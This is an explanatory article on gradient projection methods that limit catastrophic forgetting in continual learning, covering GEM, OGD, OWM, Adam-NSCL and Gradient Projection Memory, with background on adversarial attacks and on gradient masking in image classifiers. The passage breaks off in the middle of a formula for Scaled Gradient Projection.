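# Gradient projection against catastrophic forgetting, and whether it preserves adversarial robustness

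## Forgetting, adversarial attacks and the idea of projecting an update

Gradient projection is a technique for training one neural network on several tasks in a row without erasing what it learned earlier. It belongs to continual learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrives task by task and the earlier data is usually gone by the time a new task starts. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks drops sharply once the network trains on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Projection methods limit it by removing from each weight update the part that would disturb the earlier tasks. More recent work extends the technique to also protect the network's resistance to inputs deliberately altered to fool it.

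### Why a new task overwrites an old one

Training adjusts a network's weights $w$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Each step computes the weight gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly against it: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w \ell(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When a second task begins, $\ell$ covers only that task's examples, so the updates don't take the first task into account, even though both tasks use the same weights. According to Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, the weights typically end up suiting the new task and no longer suit the old one. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, attribute forgetting to new updates overwriting the network's internal representations, and add that it worsens with more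 tasks and with greater differences between them.

How severe forgetting appears depends on the test. In the task-incremental setting, each input comes with a label identifying its task, so the network can use a separate output layer for each task. In the class-incremental setting, there is no task label, and the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen. If a network learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, only the class-incremental test requires it to tell a cat from a cow.

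In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a network on them one after another with no protection against forgetting. Its final average accuracy was 61.4% in the task-incremental setting but only 7.7% in the class-incremental one. (A network that got 77% of the last task right and nothing else would score 7.7%.) Training on all ten tasks at once gave 78.8% and 49.8%, so the network had the capacity to learn them all, and it forgot the earlier ones because it was trained on the tasks in sequence.

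In the task-incremental setting, though, the task label is always available, so one can avoid forgetting entirely by training a small separate network for each task. van de Ven and colleagues did this within the same parameter budget and reached 76.8%, which only two of the eight continual learning methods they tried beat. This result is relevant to the main robustness experiments with projection, in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024), because they also give each task some layers of its own.

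### Two numbers for forgetting

The usual metrics come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished learning task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy and backward transfer are then

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

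ACC measures the network's accuracy at the end of training. BWT compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it, so a large negative value means forgetting and a positive value means that later training helped.

In a two-task example, network A scores 95% on the first task, then falls to 60% on it after learning the second to 90%. Its ACC is 75% and its BWT is −35 points. Network B also starts at 95% and keeps 94%, but reaches only 56% on the second task. Its ACC is also 75%, but its BWT is −1 point. B has forgotten very little, but it lacks plasticity, the remaining ability to learn something new, which BWT does not measure. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) adds a "learning accuracy", the average of the $R_{i,i}$, which is 92.5% for A and 75.5% for B. A method that protects old tasks by restricting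 updates can fail in the same way as B.

The same two formulas can measure robustness. Ru and colleagues perturb the test images with an attack, measure accuracy again, and compute ACC and BWT from the accuracies on the perturbed images.

### Taking the harmful part out of an update

The gradient is like an arrow in a room. If only movement along one line on the floor affects an earlier task, subtracting the arrow's shadow on that line, its projection, leaves an arrow at right angles to the line. Following this new arrow does not affect the earlier task. When the task is sensitive to many directions, the line becomes a subspace, here called the protected subspace, and each layer of the network has its own.

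In symbols, let the columns of a matrix $U$ be the protected directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other (orthonormal, so that $U^\top U = I$). The projected gradient is

$$g' = g - UU^\top g.$$

$U^\top g$ gives the component of $g$ along each protected direction. Multiplying by $U$ turns these components back into a vector, which is then subtracted from $g$. Multiplying the result by $U^\top$ gives $U^\top g - U^\top g = 0$, so it has no component in the protected subspace. For instance, with one protected direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient $g = (5, 0)$, the overlap is 3 and the part removed is $(1.8, 2.4)$. The update uses the remainder, $(3.2, -2.4)$, which is at right angles to $u$.

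The layer still learns the new task, but more slowly. For a small step, the fall in the new loss is proportional to $g^\top g'$, which equals the squared length of $g'$. In the example this is 16, compared with 25 for the unprojected gradient. If $g$ lay entirely inside the protected subspace, the layer could not learn from it.

Most other approaches to forgetting change the loss, either by adding replayed examples from old tasks or by penalizing changes to important weights. Hess and colleagues point out that projection leaves the loss unchanged and alters only the steps training takes to minimize it.

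We find $U$ with the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a matrix $X$ whose columns are vectors that represent the earlier task. In Gradient Projection Memory, the method Ru and colleagues start from, these vectors are the layer inputs, meaning the activations that enter a given layer when the network processes a sample of old images. SVD factorises $X$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are orthonormal directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds a singular value for each, in descending order. The square of a singular value measures how much of the data lies along its direction. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1, and the first two directions carry 99% of the total. Protecting only those two leaves the third free for later tasks, but makes the protection approximate.

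### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that differs from an ordinary one by a small, deliberately chosen amount and that the network gets wrong. More exactly, take an input $x$ that the network assigns correctly to class $c$. A valid input $z$ is adversarial for it if the network assigns $z$ to some other class and

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm on the left is the largest change to any single feature. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ therefore limits how much each pixel can change, but all pixels can change at once. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

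*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that such changes suffice because their effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ features with average weight size $m$, an attacker who moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. For a 32 by 32 colour image, $n$ is 3,072. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score moves by almost 1, though no pixel has visibly changed. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

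Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the true label $y$, and the derivative is with respect to the image. For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation of the allowed size. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the image changes, so a single step can miss that perturbation.

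Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. This projection acts on the attacked image and is unrelated to projecting weight updates. Attackers usually begin at a random point within the budget and may restart several times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports how one network's accuracy varied with the attack. The network, built for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. At a budget of 8 pixel levels, the network's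 robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD can fail too, often because of a badly chosen step size or loss function. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

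These figures can be interpreted only alongside their perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could achieve 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$, and the attack must have been too weak to find the adversarial examples that existed. Accuracy under PGD at one budget also cannot be compared directly with accuracy under AutoAttack at another, because both the attack and the budget differ.

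### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial inputs exist within the budget but gradient-based attacks fail to find them because the gradient gives no useful direction. It can arise almost by accident, for example when all of a network's output scores are multiplied by a large constant. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the winning class gets so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again.

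Several signs point to gradient masking. At equal budgets, a many-step attack such as PGD should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack such as FGSM, so it is suspicious when FGSM does more, especially with a smaller budget. This isn't proof, because a poorly tuned PGD can also do less damage than FGSM. Attacks that don't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. When they do, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) call it "a canonical signature of gradient masking" in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Adversarial examples made on another network should also do less damage than examples made on the target itself. The results of Mądry and colleagues show this expected pattern, with seven-step PGD leaving 50.0% accuracy when computed on the network itself and 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy.

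In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct guesses. The classifier kept 48.8% accuracy on PGD examples computed from its own gradients, but only 8.3% on examples computed from a conventionally trained network of the same architecture. The first test overstated the classifier's robustness because PGD missed adversarial inputs that already existed.

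The checks can also give conflicting results. Habibi and colleagues' own defence passes the gradient-free test, since its accuracy is higher under Square Attack (81.8%) than under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models (76.6%). But examples transferred from another network reduce its accuracy to 70.6% at the same budget, and they accept that stronger attacks may reduce it further.

### Two defences

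Later experiments on projection start from networks that already have some robustness, and they get it in one of two ways.

Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the slope of the loss around each training image. Ru and colleagues write it as

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \left\|\nabla_x H(y, \hat{y})\right\|,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the label $y$ and the network's output $\hat{y}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $\nabla_x H$, so a flatter loss leaves less to gain. By the chain rule this slope is the product of two factors: how the loss responds to the outputs, and the input gradient proper, which is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the input. The weakness of the defence is that the penalty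 acts at the training image itself. The loss may be flat there and steep a few pixel levels away, and a one-step attack would never find out.

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

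The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The network's robustness depends a good deal on which attack is used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples and cut the error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD when the perturbation budget was large, though FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD when the budget was small. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that FGSM-trained networks resist direct attacks better than black-box attacks, and attributes this to gradient masking. Ru and colleagues use FGSM examples in their adversarial training, so their results under stronger attacks deserve more weight than their results under FGSM.

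The effect of both defences is stored in the weights, which training on the next task will change. Ru and colleagues observed that robustness gained on earlier tasks is easily lost as the network learns new ones, much as accuracy is. Gradient projection may not prevent this, because the protected directions come from clean images, and an attacked image is deliberately made slightly different from those images. A network could give exactly its old answer on every old image and still be less robust, because its output may now change more steeply between them. Double Gradient Projection, the method Ru and colleagues propose, protects additional directions for this reason.

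## How projection keeps earlier outputs unchanged

Protecting robustness by projection builds on a simpler guarantee that the network's outputs on old inputs don't change. The earliest projection methods only kept the loss on old tasks from rising, and they had to store old examples to do it. Later methods instead store gradients or directions computed from each layer's inputs. The guarantee can be exact when the directions come from layer inputs.

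### Projecting only when gradients conflict

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed alongside ACC and BWT, stores some examples from every task. At each training step it computes the gradient $g$ on the new task and a gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of each earlier task $k$. If $g^\top g_k \ge 0$, the two gradients are at most 90 degrees apart, and a small step for the new task should not raise the loss on task $k$. When this holds for every earlier task, the update goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that satisfies all the constraints:

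$$\min_{\tilde g} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|g - \tilde g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g^\top g_k \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } k < t.$$

This problem has one unknown per weight, which means over a million for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100. An equivalent form, the dual, has only one unknown per earlier task, so solving it takes little compute. The slow part is computing a new gradient for every earlier task at every training step.

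GEM's guarantee assumes that the loss is close to linear over one step and that the stored examples represent their task well. How well they represent it depends on how many are stored. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, ACC rose from 48.7% with a memory of 200 examples to 65.4% with 5,120. Because the constraints are inequalities, the loss on old tasks can fall. On a sequence of rotated handwritten digits, with one pass through the data, GEM's BWT was +5 points, meaning that training on later tasks improved performance on earlier ones.

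Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, cut the cost by replacing all the constraints with one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the whole memory, computes a single gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on it, and corrects $g$ only if $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} < 0$:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

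If $g_{\text{ref}} = (0, 1)$, a new gradient of $(2, -1)$ conflicts with it and becomes $(2, 0)$, while a new gradient of $(2, 1)$ does not conflict and stays unchanged. The orthogonal projection from the previous section would change both to $(2, 0)$.

A-GEM ran about 100 times faster than GEM and needed about a tenth of the memory, with similar average accuracy. But its guarantee is weaker. Only the average loss over the stored examples should not rise, so one old task can get worse while the others improve. GEM prevents this by constraining each task separately, but that also blocks some steps that would have helped on average. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as tasks accumulated, almost every step violated at least one of GEM's constraints.

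### Storing the gradients of old outputs

The gradient of the loss carries little information about a task the network has learned well, because by the chain rule it is the gradient of the outputs multiplied by the error, which is close to zero on a well-fitted example. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, therefore protect the outputs directly. When a task ends, Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) takes a sample of its examples and computes, for each one, the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to all the weights. It orthogonalizes these vectors and stores them. During later tasks, it subtracts from every new gradient its components along the stored vectors, whether or not the new gradient conflicts with the earlier tasks.

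To first order, a step at right angles to an output's gradient doesn't change that output. This holds only near the weights where the gradient was computed. Larger steps can change the output through curvature, which the first-order argument ignores. The stored gradients also become outdated as the weights change, because they were computed when the old task ended, and recomputing them would require the old data. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that a network with many spare weights has good solutions for the new task close to the old weights, so the stored gradients should remain usable. They trained with a small learning rate, 0.001, and report that large ones hurt OGD.

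In permuted MNIST, each task is to recognise handwritten digits after a fixed shuffle of the pixels, with a different shuffle for each task. After five tasks, accuracy on the first was 79.5% with OGD, compared with 60.6% for unprotected training, 85.5% for A-GEM and 93.2% for training on all the tasks together.

Storage is a bigger problem, because each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. The digit network has about 89,000 weights, so the 200 gradients that OGD kept per task contain about 18 million numbers, and the total grows with every task. Storing 200 raw images would take about 157,000 numbers.

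### A weight gradient lies in the span of the layer's inputs

Much smaller storage is possible because of how a layer's gradient is built. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $y = Wx$, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$. Let $\delta$ be the error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to $y$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $x_j$ and affects only $y_i$, so its derivative is $\delta_i x_j$. For the whole matrix,

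$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top.$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $x$. For a batch, the gradient is the sum $\sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top$, whose rows are weighted sums of the inputs, so the gradient lies in the span of the layer inputs. This holds for any loss function, because the loss only affects $\delta$. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) builds its method on this fact. Each protected direction can be stored as a vector with one entry per layer input. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that vector has 1,000 entries, while the layer's gradient has a million.

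Layer inputs are also the right thing to protect. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the layer's output on an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. When this product is zero for every old input at every layer, the outputs of the entire network on those inputs stay exactly the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, prove it layer by layer. The input to the first layer is the image itself, which training cannot change, so

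$$(W^1 + \Delta W^1)\,x^1 = W^1 x^1 + 0 = W^1 x^1.$$

Applying $\varphi$ to the same vector gives the same result, so the second layer receives exactly the same input as before. Its weight change multiplied by that input is zero, so its output is also unchanged, and the same holds for every later layer. Since every layer's input is unchanged after this step, the argument applies again to the next step.

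Unlike OGD's guarantee, this one holds for steps of any size, because the product of the weight change and the earlier task's layer inputs stays zero however far the weights move along the permitted directions. Those inputs need to be recorded only once, at the end of the task, because the protected layers below keep producing the same values.

The proof requires everything else that affects the output to stay fixed. Saha and colleagues used no bias terms and froze the normalisation layers' parameters after the first task. In most of their experiments, they also gave each task its own output layer. Wang and colleagues penalised changes to the normalisation parameters instead of freezing them, so their networks meet the condition less strictly.

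In a small example, a layer has three inputs and one output, and the old task supplied the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. For a new example with input $(1,1,1)$, the output is 2 too high. The gradient is this error times the input, which is $(2,2,2)$. The old inputs span the first two coordinates, so projection sets those coordinates of the gradient to zero and leaves $(0,0,2)$.

With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by $(0,0,-0.2)$. Multiplying this change by either old input gives zero, so both old outputs stay the same, while the new output falls by 0.2. Without projection, the weights would have changed by $(-0.2,-0.2,-0.2)$, which would have lowered the new output by 0.6 but also the old outputs by 0.2 and 0.4. Projection makes this layer learn a third as fast, though the layer can still remove the error completely by lowering the third weight by 2.

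The protection also covers some inputs that were not in the old data. For example, $(0,1,0)$ is the difference between the two old inputs, so its output is fixed too. But the output for $(1,1,0.1)$, a slightly altered copy of the second input, changes by 0.02. In a deep network, an input can also be inside the protected subspace at the first layer but outside it at the second, because the function between them is nonlinear. So the exact guarantee covers the recorded inputs, and test images are protected only to the extent that their inputs to each layer resemble the recorded ones.

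### Projectors built from layer inputs

Orthogonal Weight Modification (OWM), which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, introduced, applied this idea before GPM. If the columns of $A$ are all the earlier inputs to a layer, OWM multiplies each new update by

$$P = I - A\left(A^\top A + \alpha I\right)^{-1} A^\top.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this projection removes everything in the span of the old inputs, provided the inverse exists, which a small positive $\alpha$ ensures. OWM keeps one square matrix $P$ per layer instead of storing $A$. $P$ has as many rows as the layer has inputs, and OWM updates it recursively from the average layer input of each batch. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons times the square of the number of inputs to each.

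Zeng and colleagues used OWM to train a classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one class at a time. It reached 75.2% accuracy, against 78.3% for training on all classes at once and 4.3% for ordinary training in sequence. In a similar test on 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the three figures were 93.5%, 97.5% and 35.9%. These results are less general than they look, because OWM only had to protect a single layer of weights. The network beneath that layer had already been trained on all or part of the same data set.

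The constant $\alpha$ also makes the protection inexact. Along a direction where the old inputs have singular value $\sigma$, $P$ lets through a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma^2 + \alpha)$ of the update. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 9$, that is 10%. In 2022, Guo, Hu and colleagues objected in *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Batch and Online Continual Learning* that a fixed $\alpha$ does not depend on the old inputs, and they recompute it from the statistics of each batch. They also argue that the error builds up with every recursive update. This second argument seems weaker, because in Zeng and colleagues' derivation the recursion is equivalent to a single inverse in which $\alpha$ appears once.

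Wang and colleagues avoid the inverse. For each layer their method, Adam-NSCL, keeps the uncentred covariance of the layer inputs,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top,$$

as a running average over all tasks. It is a square matrix of fixed size, however many tasks and examples come in. For any direction $v$, $v^\top C v$ is the average of $(x_i^\top v)^2$, so $Cv = 0$ exactly when $v$ is at right angles to every old input. Such directions form the null space of $C$, and an update whose rows lie inside it changes no old output. At each step Adam-NSCL takes the update that Adam, a widely used optimiser, proposes and projects it into this space.

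Real layer inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused, so an exact null space may not exist. Adam-NSCL therefore treats a direction as free if its singular value is at most $a$ times the smallest one. A larger $a$ lets the new task change the weights in more directions but protects the old tasks less. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, raising $a$ from 10 to 50 increased ACC from 73.8% to 75.0% but lowered BWT from −1.6 to −3.0 points. On 25 tasks made from TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the same change lowered BWT from −6.1 to −11.6 points and ACC from 58.3% to 57.1%.

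### Gradient Projection Memory step by step

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) stores only the most important directions for each layer, as the columns of a matrix $M$, which plays the role of $U$ in the previous section. Saha and colleagues' procedure is as follows.

1. Train the first task in the ordinary way.
2. Pass a small random sample of its training examples through the network (100 to 300 in their experiments). For each layer, collect the layer inputs as the columns of a matrix $R$.
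3. Apply SVD to $R$ to get directions $u_i$ and their singular values $\sigma_i$.
4. Keep the first $k$ directions, where $k$ is the smallest number that passes the energy threshold $\epsilon_{\text{th}}$: $$\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \epsilon_{\text{th}} \sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$ These directions become the columns of $M$.
5. Train the next task, replacing each layer's weight gradient $G$ with $G - G M M^\top$. This applies the projection to every row of $G$.
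6. Collect layer inputs $R_2$ from the task just learned and subtract the part that $M$ already covers: $\hat R_2 = R_2 - M M^\top R_2$. Apply SVD to the remainder and add its leading directions to $M$ until the old and new directions together hold the required share of the energy in $R_2$. Then go back to step 5.

The subtraction in step 6 makes every added direction orthogonal to those already stored, so GPM doesn't store the same direction twice. If a new task produces layer inputs much like the old ones, it adds few directions or none. GPM keeps no images and runs SVD only once per task.

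The threshold and the perturbation budget are both written as epsilon, but they are different quantities. Saha and colleagues set the threshold between 0.95 and 1, and in some experiments raised it slightly with each task. In the small example, the squared singular values of the two old inputs are 2.62 and 0.38, or 87% and 13% of the energy, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps both directions and the old outputs don't change.

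A threshold of 0.85 keeps only the first direction, roughly $(0.85, 0.53, 0)$. Projection then changes the gradient from $(2,2,2)$ to about $(-0.34, 0.55, 2)$, and one update with a step size of 0.1 changes the old outputs by +0.034 and −0.021. These changes are small, but they can add up over the thousands of steps it takes to train on a task.

Suppose the layer used a threshold of 0.95 and has now learned the new example. In step 6, GPM subtracts the part of $(1,1,1)$ that the stored directions cover, leaving $(0,0,1)$. The stored directions contain only two thirds of this input's energy, which is below the threshold, so GPM adds $(0,0,1)$ as a third direction. All three directions are now protected, so the layer cannot learn anything more.

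*Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) bounds the damage from leaving weak directions unprotected. Its method restricts the weight change to directions with small singular values from the outset and trains only the coefficients. For any old input, the layer's output can then move by at most the largest singular value among the free directions times the spectral norm (the size) of the weight change. With the 0.85 threshold, the bound for the single step above is 0.13, several times the actual movement. The bound applies to one layer that still receives its old inputs. In a deep network, a small movement in the first layer's output changes what the second layer receives, and the errors can add up.

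The same method works for convolutional layers. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over each small window, or patch, of its input. If each patch is written as a row of a matrix $X$ and each filter as a column of $W$, the convolution is the product $XW$. The gradient is $X^\top \Delta$, where $\Delta$ holds the errors at every position, so its columns lie in the span of the patches. GPM therefore puts patches instead of whole inputs into $R$, and it projects with $G - M M^\top G$ because the filters are columns.

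In the network that Saha and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, the second convolutional layer has 3 by 3 filters over 64 channels, so each patch has 576 entries. This layer receives 144 patches per image, and the condition for unchanged outputs has to hold for all of them. A fully connected layer receives only one vector per image.

### GPM's results in 2021

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on four sequences of image tasks. Split miniImageNet divides a 100-class photograph collection into tasks the same way split CIFAR-100 does. 5-Datasets consists of five unrelated collections: everyday objects, handwritten digits, house numbers, letters and clothing. Joint training, on all tasks at once, is an upper reference. The last column gives GPM's storage as a share of the maximum, at which no layer would have any free directions left.

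| Sequence | Tasks | Network | ACC | BWT (points) | Joint training | Storage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 100 units | 93.9% | −3 | 96.7% | 69% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | AlexNet type, five layers | 72.5% | 0 | 79.6% | 55% |
| Split miniImageNet | 20 | Reduced ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 0 | 69.5% | 76% |
| 5-Datasets | 5 | Reduced ResNet-18 | 91.2% | −1 | 91.5% | 78% |

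Forgetting was close to zero in three of the four. On split CIFAR-100, GPM did slightly better than HAT (72.1%), which learns masks to protect the units each task depends on, and than replaying stored examples (71.7%). The lead over HAT is within the spread of the five runs. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reached 68.8%, and A-GEM reached 64.0% with a BWT of −15 points.

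GPM was also the fastest method there. It took 770 seconds in total, with 3% of that time spent updating its memory, while replay took 1,147 seconds. On miniImageNet, with ten passes through each task's data, the memory updates took 30% of GPM's time and replay was faster.

The poor result that Saha and colleagues report for OWM on split CIFAR-100 may come from the set-up as much as from the method. They report 50.9%, with a BWT of −30 points, and conclude that OWM scales poorly to convolutional networks. On a ten-task split of the same data, Wang and colleagues got 68.9% from OWM, with a BWT of −1.9. They used a different network, ResNet-18, and different training settings, and they mention that OWM's constant is hard to tune. For the same reason, Adam-NSCL's 73.8% doesn't show that it is better than GPM.

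GPM's results are for the task-incremental setting, except on permuted MNIST. Saha and colleagues also ran one class-incremental test, with the network learning the ten digits one class at a time. GPM's ACC was 70.7% with a BWT of −26 points, while a method that replays generated examples of old classes reached 81.8%. Saha and colleagues concluded that some replay is probably unavoidable in this setting. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025) instead adds self-supervised training to Adam-NSCL, and reports better results than the methods it compares with in both settings.

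Even where GPM forgot nothing, it scored 7 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 9 points below on miniImageNet, so it must have learned the individual tasks less well. This may be partly because joint training uses all the data together, and partly because the free space shrinks as GPM learns more tasks.

Saha and colleagues list how many directions each layer stored. On permuted MNIST, the second layer has 100 inputs and therefore 100 possible directions. The first task took 60 of them, and the next five took 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1. From the seventh task on, that layer could not change, so all further learning had to happen in the other two layers. On CIFAR-100, the third convolutional layer had used 473 of its 512 directions after ten tasks. Hess and colleagues add that orthogonal projection works worst when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily, because the new task then needs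 the protected directions. Several later variants relax the constraint for this reason.

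## Keeping enough room to learn new tasks

GPM keeps every direction it reserves, so each task leaves less room for the next. For example, if a layer has 256 inputs and every task adds 40 new directions, GPM has reserved 240 directions after six tasks, leaving 16. Training on the seventh task can still change the layer along those 16, but GPM then reserves them too. From the eighth task on, the projected gradient is zero and the layer can't change.

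Learning slows down well before that, because a shorter gradient reduces the new task's loss by less. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, projection would leave on average only 16/256 of its squared length, about 6%, after six tasks. Real gradients aren't random, so the share that remains depends on how much of the new task's layer inputs falls outside the reserved directions.

Once a layer has no free directions left, only the other layers can learn new tasks, as happened on permuted MNIST. Layers also start with very different amounts of room. For the AlexNet-type network that most of these papers train on split CIFAR-100, *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists 48 possible directions in the first layer and 2,048 in the fifth. *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space* (2022)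 warns that the free space can run out after a few tasks. It makes the activations sparse so that each task's layer inputs span fewer directions. Double Gradient Projection uses up the room sooner because it stores extra directions.

### The energy threshold as a dial

The energy threshold determines how many directions each task reserves. Suppose six directions carry 60%, 25%, 10%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the energy in a task's layer inputs. A threshold of 0.95 reserves three of them, 0.97 reserves four and 0.99 reserves five. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 protects another 4.5% of the energy but leaves later tasks one free direction instead of three.

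Raising the threshold therefore reduces forgetting but also reduces plasticity. On split CIFAR-100, GPM starts with a threshold of 0.97 and raises it by 0.003 with each task, reaching 0.997 by the tenth. Yang and colleagues found that GPM's accuracy drops significantly at thresholds of about 0.97 and above. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) still uses a high threshold of 0.99.

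The interference caused by a low threshold can also get worse over time. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity* argues that an approximate null space allows some interference, which then makes later estimates of the null space less accurate.

### Why overlapping tasks are the hard case

*TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives two toy examples. In one, the second task has the same labels as the first and the same inputs with their signs flipped. If the first task left a layer with weights $W$, the second needs $-W$. But both sets of inputs span the same subspace, so the second task's gradient lies entirely inside the protected directions. Projection removes all of it, and the layer stays at $W$. In the other, the two tasks' inputs are at right angles, so projection removes nothing and the network learns the second task at full speed without disturbing the first.

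Real tasks fall in between. A task that closely resembles an earlier one uses little of the room left for later tasks, but projection removes most of its gradient's length because the blocked directions are the ones it could have reused. This is harmless if the old weights already suit the new task, but it hurts learning when the same features have to produce different outputs.

### Smaller steps along protected directions

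Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Gradient Projection Continual Learning* (2023), split the old tasks' feature space into two parts and constrain updates strictly in one and more loosely in the other. Scaled Gradient Projection (SGP), from Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, goes further and gives every stored direction its own degree of protection. After the first task, direction $i$ with singular value $\sigma_i$ gets the importance

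$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\alpha+1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max}},$$

and later gradients become

$$G' = G - G M \Lambda M^\top,$$

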